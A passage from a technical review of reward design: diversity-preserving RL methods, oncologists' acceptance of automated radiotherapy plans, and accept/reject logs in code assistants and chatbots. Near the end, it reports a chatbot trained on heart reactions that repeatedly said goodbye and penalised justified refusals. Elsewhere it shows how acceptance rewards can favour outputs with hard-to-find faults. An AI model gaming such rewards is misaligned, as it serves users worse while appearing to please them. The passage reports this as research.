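MARA's answers scored higher, and the version with a forward KL penalty produced more distinct kinds of answer. This gain is only suggestive, because the standard errors on those counts are about 0.25. Diversity of meaning was no better than with GRPO.

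In drug discovery, MARA modified the rewards of REINVENT, an established method for training models that generate molecules, and generated 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT alone across two tasks and two thresholds. The number of structurally separate groups didn't consistently rise, so many of the extra molecules may have been variants of ones REINVENT also generated.

### Changing the gradient

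Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, a method they call *inverse probability scaling* (IPS). Suppose outputs A and B are acceptable, C is not, and the policy adjusts one score per output. As in the previous section, an output's score rises at the rate p · (reward − average reward), where p is the output's current probability.

| | A | B | C |
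|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in score | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Reward divided by probability | 1.67 | 5 | 0 |
| Change in score with IPS | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Under ordinary training, A's score rises faster than B's only because the policy samples A more often. Dividing by the probability cancels this advantage. Sinha and colleagues show that the ratio between two outputs then changes at the rate

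d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) · Σr

For A and B, the first term is zero and the second is negative as long as A is more likely. Training therefore continues until A and B each have a probability of one half. In general, training settles when each output's probability is proportional to its reward. If the reward is the probability that an output is accepted, the final distribution is those acceptance probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

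The average IPS update is Σ r(y) · ∇log π(y), which reduces forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. This is Khalifa and colleagues' distributional policy gradient update with r(y) in place of P(y), so the base model no longer affects the target unless developers add a KL penalty.

IPS-GRPO estimates an outcome's probability from its share of a group of samples. If every answer in a group is a different text, each has the same share and the scaling has no effect, so developers have to decide which answers count as the same outcome. In a test with two equally rewarded endpoints on a grid, IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often but used only a few of the routes to each.

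The strongest evidence comes from HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model proposes explanations that fit some observations. The set of valid explanations is finite and known, so breadth can be measured directly by the recovery rate, which is the share of valid explanations that appears in the model's samples. All three methods had the same rewards and sampling budgets.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
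|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These large gains depend on tuning. IPS-GRPO sets a minimum for the estimated probability, because dividing by a very small number makes training unstable. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with groups of 16 and a minimum of 0.2. Increasing the group size to 32 with the same minimum reduced recovery to 25.6%, though all the tested settings still beat GRPO.

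Sinha and colleagues also tested IPS-GRPO on molecular tasks with the same names as MARA's, but the two sets of results are not comparable. On one task at the lower threshold, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules and REINVENT found 1. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules on the task with the same name, more than the 5,000 candidates that Sinha and colleagues let each method test.

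### Matching a distribution within a group

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train the policy to match probabilities that depend on the reward. In the notation used here, the basic loss for each sampled output is

(log Z(x) + log π(y) − r(y)/β − log base(y))²

A small extra network learns Z(x). The loss is zero for every output only if π is the tilted distribution, so the basic version has the same target as ordinary RLHF. If π gives an acceptable output more probability than this target does, the error is positive and training lowers that output's probability.

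The practical version changes the target. Zhu and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the answer's length, because long answers otherwise caused exploding gradients. Setting the new loss to zero gives

π(y) = base(y) · exp(length · (r(y)/β − log Z))

If two correct answers have the same reward and one is twice as long, FlowRL multiplies the longer answer's base probability by the square of the factor it uses for the shorter one. It also standardises rewards within each group, so a correct answer's reward depends on how many other answers in the group were correct.

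Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. They averaged accuracy over 16 answers per problem, which measures how often a single attempt succeeds rather than how varied the solutions are, but they also report more varied solutions.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that FlowRL is still prone to concentrating on a few solutions because it minimises reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues agree that it minimises reverse KL, and explain that they use this direction because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible policy can match a broad target under either direction of KL, so the use of reverse KL doesn't settle whether FlowRL concentrates on a few solutions. The HypoSpace results are more informative. FlowRL recovered fewer solutions than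 GRPO on two of the three tasks. Sinha and colleagues ran that comparison to test their own method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Li and colleagues' alternative, DMPO, compares the outputs in each sampled group with one another. The target share of output i depends on its reward, and its current share depends on φ_i, its average log-probability per token:

target share = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

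current share = exp(φ_i) / Σ exp(φ_j)

(Here α is a temperature, unrelated to the α in α-DPG.) DMPO adds the average squared difference between these shares to the GRPO loss.

Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to forward KL, but the group contains only outputs that the current policy sampled. Unlike forward KL, the comparison therefore leaves out any acceptable output that the policy no longer produces.

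The current shares can also be nearly equal when the answers' actual probabilities differ greatly. Suppose two correct answers of 200 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4 per token. Their current shares are 55% and 45%, yet the first answer is e⁴⁰ times as likely as the second. The loss constrains this per-token average rather than the probability of the whole answer, so Li and colleagues' claim that the policy samples answers in proportion to exp(r/α) when the loss reaches zero doesn't follow.

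DMPO performed well on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Quality here is a solution's value relative to a standard solver's, with invalid solutions counting as zero. The problems in this table included images.

| Method | Valid solutions | Quality | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
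| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

DMPO found better solutions, but these results don't show how many different ones it kept. Li and colleagues report that DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which they interpret as "structured diversity". Lower entropy normally means less variety, so this is some evidence against the claim of broad coverage.

The matching term alone scored 38.5% on quality, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining the two. The paper's ablation table makes a closer comparison hard, because its figures for full DMPO appear to come from the text version of the benchmark and its GRPO figures from the image version.

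### Costs and requirements

| Method | Target | What it requires | Single-sample result against GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | Filtered model | A reliable checker, base probabilities, an estimate of Z | 62.0% against 70.0% on Lean |
| MARA | Equal probability above a threshold | A meaningful threshold, base probabilities | Higher average reward on chat |
| IPS-GRPO | Proportional to reward | Outcomes that recur within a group | HypoSpace recovery rates don't measure this |
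| FlowRL | Tilted distribution, changed by length | Base probabilities, a learned Z | Higher in its own tests; in Li and colleagues', lower on mathematics but slightly higher on optimisation |
| DMPO | GRPO's, with probability spread within each group | Groups with varied outputs | 44.5% against 42.5% on mathematics |

None of these papers tests α-DPG, MARA, IPS-GRPO and DMPO against one another. They compare α-DPG with several versions of GRPO on Lean, IPS-GRPO with GRPO and FlowRL on HypoSpace, and DMPO with GRPO and FlowRL on optimisation and mathematics. FlowRL's results against GRPO on mathematics conflict, but they came from different starting models and training data, so neither directly refutes the other.

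How much the loss in single-sample accuracy matters also depends on how many samples a user will draw. On Lean, GRPO did much better than the starting model with one attempt, but the starting model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG overtook the version of GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs at about four attempts.

The choice of target also determines how much damage a checker's mistakes can do. Suppose the checker in the running example wrongly accepts a sixth option that the base model produces once in a million draws. The filtered model would produce it about once in half a million. The MARA or IPS-GRPO target would give it the same probability as each of the three acceptable options, one quarter. If the sixth option were instead a good recommendation that the base model rarely produced, this equal weighting would be an advantage, provided that training ever sampled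 that option.

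## What does an expert's acceptance of a recommendation record?

A decision-support system gets its labels from experts at work, whose verdicts depend on more than the recommendation itself. A program that checks formal proofs, by contrast, gives the same verdict whoever runs it. Radiotherapy planning is a good case for studying expert verdicts because researchers have trained models on approved treatment plans for years, and several hospitals have asked oncologists to judge the results without knowing which plans came from a machine.

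### How a radiotherapy plan gets approved

In radiotherapy, a linear accelerator sends X-ray beams into the patient from several angles. A treatment plan sets the shape and strength of the beams, which determine the dose at every point in the body, measured in gray (Gy). The plan should give the tumour a high dose while keeping the dose to the surrounding organs low. For throat cancer, written criteria may require at least 66.5 Gy in 99% of the main target and an average of at most 26 Gy in each parotid, a salivary gland.

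A planner enters goals into optimisation software, which produces a plan. An oncologist reviews it and usually asks for changes, often over several rounds, before approving it. *Knowledge-based planning* is meant to shorten this process by learning from earlier patients. A model predicts a suitable dose distribution from a new patient's scan, and an optimisation program then searches for beam settings that would deliver a dose close to it.

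### A discriminator that never sees a rejected plan

In *Automated Treatment Planning in Radiation Therapy using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Mahmood, Babier and colleagues (2018) used a GAN for the prediction step. They trained it on 15,657 image slices from 130 patients with throat cancer and tested it on another 87 patients. They describe the generator as the treatment planner and the discriminator as the oncologist who critiques the planner's work.

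However, the discriminator's task differed from an oncologist's. At each training step, it received one dose distribution from an approved plan and one from the generator. It never received a draft that an oncologist had sent back, although planning regularly produces them. It therefore learned to detect whether a dose resembled past practice. Like option 1 in the running example, an unusual plan that an oncologist would approve can score as low as one that an oncologist would reject.

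The training loss also included the average absolute difference between the generated dose and the approved one, with a weight of 90. On its own, this term is smallest when the model predicts the median dose at each point. Suppose oncologists approve three plans equally often for the same anatomy, and each plan gives 40 Gy to a different one of three organs and 20 Gy to the other two. The median prediction gives 20 Gy to all three organs, a plan that nobody approved and that may be impossible to deliver. The discriminator discourages such blends, and the optimisation step corrects many undeliverable doses. But the data contain only one approved plan per patient, so this term penalises any other plan, even one that the oncologist would also have approved.

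### Approved plans often miss the written criteria

*Knowledge-based automated planning with three-dimensional generative adversarial networks* (Babier, Mahmood and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to predict the whole three-dimensional dose. According to the abstract, the best automated plans met close to 77% of the clinical criteria, while the approved plans for the same patients met 64%. The paper's detailed results imply about 67% for the approved plans, so the gap may be nearer 10 percentage points than 13.

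Oncologists approved plans that missed about a third of the criteria. Meeting every criterion is generally impossible, partly because the targets are close to healthy organs, so an oncologist has to decide which criteria to give up. The approved plan reflects that decision for one patient.

The detailed results also show where the higher score came from:

| Plans | Organ criteria met | Target criteria met | All criteria met |
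|---|---|---|---|
| Approved clinical plans | 67% | 69% | 67% |
| 3D GAN | 74% | 52% | 68% |
| 3D GAN with rescaled dose | 68% | 99.5% | 77% |

Without rescaling, the GAN's plans met almost the same share of criteria as the approved plans, although they spared organs more and covered targets less. The improvement came from a fixed rule that scaled up the whole predicted dose just enough to meet every target criterion. The developers had to supply this part of the written standard separately because the GAN did not learn it by imitating approved plans.

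Even after rescaling, only 78% of the automated plans met every criterion that the corresponding approved plan had met. We can't tell whether the oncologists would have accepted the other 22%, because Babier and colleagues scored the plans against written criteria and past plans instead of asking oncologists to review them.

*OpenKBP* (Babier, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a later benchmark for comparing dose prediction methods, is further removed from expert acceptance. It contains doses for 340 patients. A GAN trained on 217 clinical plans had predicted these doses, an optimisation program had adjusted them, and fixed rules had corrected or removed poor ones. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the output of another automated system rather than plans that oncologists had approved.

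### Acceptable is not the same as preferred

*Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) compared automated and conventional plans for 22 patients. Oncologists who didn't know which plan was which rated 86% of the automated plans and 95% of the conventional ones acceptable. When choosing a plan for treatment, they picked the conventional plan 11 times and the automated plan 4 times. They called the two equivalent 6 times and rejected both once.

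The automated plans had an acceptance rate of 86%, but reviewers chose them outright in only 18% of cases. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that physicians in routine practice often see a single plan and have to decide whether it is acceptable, not whether it exactly matches their preferences.

The three rejected automated plans also show that reviewers can reject a plan for a reason other than its dose. In three patients, the software that outlines the target drew it overlapping a healthy organ, so the planning model could not both treat the target and stay within the organ's dose limit. Reviewers rated no automated dose distribution unacceptable on any of the four dose criteria. A reward model trained on the overall verdicts would still give the rejected plans' dose distributions low scores.

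Studies also differ in what they mean by "acceptable". In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), three reviewers assessed plans for 20 patients. They approved manual plans for treatment in 55 of 60 reviews, but scored them as "unacceptable" in 12 of 60. If both counts come from the same reviews, the reviewers both approved a plan and scored it as unacceptable in at least seven reviews. They also rated the automated plan superior in 45 of 60 reviews, unlike the oncologists in Neugebauer and colleagues' study.

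*A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a GAN-based system for planning radioactive implants in the prostate. It reports that 90% of the plans were acceptable, but that 60% needed minor changes and 30% needed major ones, so few, if any, were ready to use.

Judging acceptability can also be close to a calculation. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, Nemoto, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists to judge a plan acceptable if it met the dose limits in written protocols. Both accepted all 16 automated plans. One preferred the automated plan to the manual one in about two thirds of cases and the other in 37.5%, a difference of only four or five cases.

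### Reviewers with different standards

*Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* (Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues, 2022) compared plans that two models and a human planner each prepared for 20 patients. Four oncologists judged all the plans without knowing their source. They found 90% of one model's plans acceptable, 95% of the other's and 90% of the manual plans.

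The oncologists' preferences differed much more. One never preferred a model's plan to the manual one, and another preferred a model's plan for only one patient. The other two preferred the models' plans relatively often and praised how well the full prescribed dose covered the target, whereas the first oncologist favoured coverage at 95% of that dose. Every plan already gave at least 95% of the prescribed dose to 98% of the target, so the oncologists disagreed about what to aim for beyond that minimum.

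Because all four oncologists judged every plan, Kneepkens and colleagues could separate differences between reviewers from differences between plans. This is much harder with clinical records in which only one oncologist reviews each plan. Standards also change over time. The hospital added a criterion for the average target dose after the models were trained, so the models had learned from plans made under an older standard.

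Reviewers also disagree about what needs improving. *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), a published debate about automated planning, cites a study in which three physicians flagged organs whose dose they wanted to improve. For 83% of the flagged organs, only one physician had asked for a change.

### When the choice determines treatment

McIntosh and colleagues tested the effect of real stakes at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto (*Nature Medicine*, 2021). *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), published by the hospital network, UHN, reports that oncologists compared a machine's treatment plan with a human planner's for 100 patients with prostate cancer, without knowing which was which. They judged 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and chose them in 72% of comparisons.

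The oncologists chose the machine's plan 83% of the time for patients who had already been treated, but 61% of the time for patients about to start treatment, who would receive the chosen plan. Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, reports 50 patients in each group. If each patient counts as one choice, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 5 to 39 percentage points, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

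A higher threshold for real patients would not explain the drop, because the oncologists were choosing between two plans and would have applied it to both. Distrust of machines is also unlikely to explain it, since they didn't know which plan was which. Tom Purdie, a leader of the study, told Borfitz that when the two plans were of comparable quality, physicians seemed to choose the one most like those they had used before. Zhang and colleagues found a similar preference for familiar text among annotators.

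It is less clear whether physicians let familiarity decide only between equally good plans. Purdie described the machine's plans as different from the human ones but equal in overall quality. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the plans that physicians came to choose less often as quantitatively superior. If that is right, physicians sometimes gave up measurable quality for a more familiar plan.

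Machine plans sometimes keep their support in clinical use. Cardenas and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians' preference for them fell by several percentage points, but also a blinded trial in which clinicians chose the automated plan for 29 of 30 patients with head and neck cancer. According to UHN, the Toronto hospital went on to use machine plans for most of its patients with prostate cancer.

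### Partial acceptance and the effort of checking

An expert can also accept part of a recommendation. In one experiment, 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, with advice from an AI system. The system advised on intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

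The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's on both treatments 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. Most of the matches would probably have happened without the advice, so a match does not show that the clinician followed it. With only 24 decisions made without the AI, the difference between 42% and 33% could be due to chance.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI's advice, and two followed at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or ignored it, depending on how certain they were. The other twelve sometimes "negotiated" with it by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing a dose, or delaying one treatment. A yes-or-no label can't represent these decisions. Eleven participants also wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan, so in practice a clinician might reject advice because of information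 the AI never had.

Radiotherapy planners also edit plans that already meet their goals. Cardenas and colleagues cite a breast-cancer study in which planners adjusted 35% of such automated plans. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (2026) found that manual changes helped automated plans meet all clinical goals for more patients, but that the average reduction in predicted complications was small and probably not clinically relevant. Counting every edit as a rejection would therefore understate the quality of the original plans.

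Acceptance also depends on how much work a recommendation creates. In a survey cited by Cardenas and colleagues, 62% of treatment planners said that automated plans were less useful because they were difficult to modify. Purdie told Borfitz that clinicians might not adopt an AI with better results if those results were complicated to access.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust even when a recommendation is wrong.

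### A model of an acceptance label

We can combine these influences in a simple model. Suppose reviewer k sees recommendation y for case x in context c. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = e · σ(q + b_k + m_c) + (1 − e) · d

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the other terms are:

- q, the quality of the recommendation by a standard that all reviewers share
- b_k, reviewer k's own leaning for or against this kind of recommendation
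- m_c, the effect of the context, such as the stakes or the alternatives on offer
- e, the chance that the reviewer checks the recommendation closely, which falls as checking takes more effort
- d, the chance that the reviewer accepts it without a close check

All of these except d can vary with the case and the recommendation. Pooled labels contain x, y and the verdict, but not the reviewer, context or effort. With enough labels, a flexible reward model converges to the average acceptance probability over the reviewers and contexts that happened to accompany each recommendation. It therefore reflects quality, reviewer, context and effort.

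Whether an expert accepts a recommendation depends partly on who the expert is. Suppose one oncologist would accept treatment plans 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and another would accept them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. If each contributes half the labels, both plans score 0.6. If the first contributes 80% of the labels, the plans score 0.78 and 0.42, so the ranking depends on how many labels each oncologist contributes.

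Pooling the two groups in the Toronto study gives the machine's plan a 72% chance of selection, which is too low for past patients and too high for new ones. The groups differ by about 1.1 on the log-odds scale of a Bradley–Terry reward. Pooling distorts the reward more when context and type of recommendation are correlated. For example, if reviewers judged machine plans mostly in simulations and human plans mostly before treatment, the effect of the setting would appear in the reward model as a difference between the plans.

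If reviewers share a preference for familiar plans, the reward model learns to treat familiarity as part of quality, and collecting more labels from them does not correct this. Asking people to judge new outputs can therefore extend a model beyond its training data, as in the HumanGAN experiments, but only as far as the reviewers will accept unfamiliar outputs.

**Effort.** Differences in how closely reviewers check can change the ranking in either direction:

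| Plan | Accepted if checked | Chance of a close check | Score if d = 0.1 | Score if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, hard to check | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mediocre, easy to check | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Poor, hard to check | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When reviewers usually reject what they haven't checked (d = 0.1), the mediocre plan scores higher than the good one. When they usually accept what they haven't checked (d = 0.9), the poor plan scores as high as the mediocre one. If reviewers always checked the poor plan, its score would be only 0.30. Training on these labels would therefore favour plans whose faults are hard to find.

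The reward model learns differences in quality but understates them. In the table, the difference between the good and poor plans falls from 0.6 with full checking to 0.3 with either value of d. As with evenly reduced attention in Xing's model, checking every plan half the time would keep the ranking correct, but developers would have to halve β to keep the same tilted distribution.

Recording who reviewed each plan, and in what setting, would only partly separate these influences. If we add the same amount to every reviewer's leaning b_k and subtract it from q, all the acceptance probabilities stay the same. So if every oncologist at a hospital prefers the same style of plan, we can't tell from their labels whether that style is better for patients or only customary there.

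## What reward does a system learn from accept and reject logs?

Code editors collect far more accept and reject decisions than hospitals do. An assistant such as GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor, a code editor with a similar feature called Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. With so many labels, sampling error matters much less than the choice of reward and the gaps in the logs.

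### A reward with a threshold

Rejected suggestions distract programmers, so the system also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose developers want it to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above t. They can set the reward at 1 − t for an acceptance, −t for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with acceptance probability p then has an expected reward of

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

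This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. In Jain's example, t is 25% and the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. Because silence earns a reward of zero, there is an absolute threshold, which a reward model trained only on comparisons lacks.

A policy that maximises expected reward always shows the option most likely to be accepted, even when other options are also above the threshold. If the five options in the running example have acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, their expected rewards at t = 25% are 0.65, 0.35, 0.05, −0.25 and −0.25. Options 1 to 3 are all better than silence, but the policy shows only option 1. Raising t to 50% lowers every option's reward by 0.25, which makes option 3 worse than silence but doesn't change the gaps between the options. With a KL penalty, t therefore affects how often the system makes a suggestion, while the acceptance probabilities,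 β and the base model determine how it divides its suggestions among the options.

Cursor trains Tab on a more complicated reward, which also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Each update needs accept and reject data on the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version, collects users' responses and trains again. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

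The company reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate rose because the model showed fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users had accepted 20 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 20 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 80 to 59.

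GitHub published similar figures for a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The November 2025 release showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the previous version and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that accepted suggestions fell by about 4%, so an acceptance rate can rise while the system provides slightly less help.

### Acceptance is not time saved

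The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion would save. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive it from four quantities: the time V to check the suggestion, the delay L while it loads, the time W to write the code by hand, and the time E to edit the suggestion after accepting it. If a rejection leaves W unchanged, showing the suggestion saves on average

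W − [V + L + pE + (1 − p)W] = p(W − E) − V − L

The suggestion is worth showing when p is above

P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose a long suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and 5 to edit, and the same text would take 30 seconds to write by hand. With no delay, P* is 12%. For a short suggestion that takes 1 second to check, needs no editing and would take 3 seconds to write, P* is 33%. A fixed threshold of 25% would hide the long suggestion at p = 20%, although showing it would save an average of 2 seconds. It would show the short one at p = 30%, which would waste an average of 0.1 seconds.

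Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well. Their best prediction of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they used the acceptance probability alone. Their logs came from 535 Microsoft programmers who had seen about 169,000 Copilot suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. In a test on past data, their filter could hide 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

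They calculate that this filter would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but expect this to be an overestimate. The formula does understate the loss of accepted suggestions. Programmers accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, which is 4.6% of all suggestions and a fifth of all the accepted ones. Subtracting these from the accepted suggestions gives an acceptance rate of about 38%.

Using acceptance probability to choose between suggestions is riskier than using it to hide bad ones. For example, programmers might accept 80% of short suggestions that each save 2 seconds, but only 40% of long ones that each save 30 seconds.

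| | Short suggestion | Long suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probability | 80% | 40% |
| Expected threshold reward at t = 25% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Expected time saved | 1.6 seconds | 12 seconds |

The reward is higher for the short suggestion, although the long one saves more than seven times as much time. Splitting a long suggestion into single lines would also raise the acceptance rate, because a single line is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion.

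Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias on 164 programming problems with known solutions. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion, then checked which opening portion of each correct solution the model rated highest. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the top-rated portion was in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, the model showed no clear preference for short portions.

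This is evidence of a bias in the predictor, but not of the bias's effect on programmers, because nobody trained or deployed a system using this reward. Mozannar and colleagues add that they trained their predictor only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

GitHub later reached a similar conclusion about Copilot. *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. GitHub reports a 20% rise in that count and a 12% rise in the acceptance rate for its newer model. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem and wrote overly long completions full of comments.

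A reward can include length and reading effort explicitly. For text messages, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, measure reward in units of the time it takes to type one character. An accepted suggestion of n characters earns n minus a reading cost of an + b, and an ignored one incurs the reading cost alone. The expected reward is

n(p − a) − b

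so showing the suggestion pays when p is above a + b/n. With their default values, a is about 0.08 and b about 0.12. A one-character suggestion then needs an acceptance probability of 19%, and a ten-character one needs 9%.

In simulations where the user makes no typing errors and accepts every correct suggestion, reinforcement learning on this reward made typing no faster than a fixed confidence threshold did. In a study with nine real users, looking at a suggestion took about 10 milliseconds when it matched the intended word and about 50 when it didn't, whatever its length. Time saved is therefore a better goal than acceptance, but developers need measurements of real users to set the reward's time penalties.

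### Verdicts that nobody gave

Logs contain verdicts only on what the system showed. This is known as the *selective labels* problem: earlier decisions determine which labels exist.

Selective labels make some errors last longer than others. Suppose a system shows only suggestions whose estimated acceptance probability is above 25%. If it estimates 40% for a type of suggestion that programmers accept 10% of the time, it will show many of them and correct the estimate from the rejections. If it estimates 10% for a type that programmers would accept 40% of the time, it will never show any, so the error will remain however large the log becomes.

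Developers can fix this by occasionally showing suggestions that the system would normally hide. If the system shows such a suggestion in 1% of the cases where it arises, giving each verdict on it a weight of 100 corrects for its rarity. Weighting cannot correct for a suggestion that has no chance of appearing. This method also shows users some suggestions that the system predicts they will reject, which is a minor problem in a code editor but could be unacceptable in a hospital.

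Other records have different gaps. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. They show the final code but not abandoned edits or the order of changes, and they include almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone. The model did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions, and training on those gave much better results.

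Even a recorded rejection may be weak evidence of a suggestion's quality. Copilot logs a rejection when the programmer keeps typing, whether they found a mistake or never looked. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their own sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking about the code or checking documentation. Predictions of acceptance were 62% accurate without these labels and 84% with them. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on the programmer's state, which ordinary logs don't record. Mozannar and colleagues also note that a rejected suggestion may still be useful, for instance by giving the programmer an idea.

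### When only approval leaves a record

Some logs record approval but not disapproval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users can give to messages from Meta's AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The training data treated every other message as a negative example, although most users who are happy with a reply presumably don't react.

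The chance of a heart is roughly

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

The second factor varies between replies, so the reward model can rank them incorrectly. For example, users often give hearts when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. If the factor were the same for every reply, the ranking would be correct and only the scale of the scores would be wrong.

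Han and colleagues trained Llama models on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared the models on live users.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

When the heart reward had the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Average scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The heart reward also penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

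The reward model nevertheless predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained on the heart reward, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. This is good evidence that the reward model learned what users react to, but it doesn't show that training on its scores gives users better answers. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

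The reward model's scores also overstate the probability of a heart, because Han and colleagues raised the share of positive examples from 0.1% to 10% for training. This multiplies the odds by about 111, so a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%.

### Training directly on single verdicts

Developers can also train a policy on accept and reject labels without a separate reward model. The best-known method is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It needs only a verdict on each output, whereas DPO needs pairs of outputs for the same input. For each labelled output y, let

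u = β · (log[policy(y | x)/base(y | x)] − z)

where z is an estimate of the policy's average KL divergence from the base model, which training treats as a constant. KTO maximises the average of w₁ · σ(u) over accepted outputs and w₀ · σ(−u) over rejected ones, where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and developers choose the weights w₁ and w₀.

Suppose reviewers accept y with probability p. Since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the average contribution of y is a constant plus

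(w₁ + w₀) · (p − t) · σ(u), with t = w₀/(w₁ + w₀)

This contains the threshold reward, p − t, so KTO raises the probability of outputs that reviewers accept at a rate above t and lowers the probability of the others. If each acceptance and each rejection has the same weight, t is 50%. If developers instead choose weights so that acceptances and rejections have the same total weight, t equals the overall acceptance rate in the log.

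The weights matter a lot when acceptances are rare. On data like the heart reactions, equal weights would set t to 50%, so training would push down almost every reply, including the most popular ones. Balanced weights would set t to about 0.1%, so training would push up every reply that earned hearts more often than average.

KTO doesn't estimate acceptance probabilities, so its policy should not converge to rescaled acceptance or to the filtered model. Its formula doesn't reward producing an output in proportion to p, the share of recorded acceptances. Because p includes acceptances whatever their cause, KTO is also subject to the same gaps in the logs as a reward model.

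### What happens after acceptance

Using acceptance as a reward can reward bad advice as well as good. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that people often accept incorrect AI suggestions even when they could have made the right decision alone, according to Harvard's engineering school.

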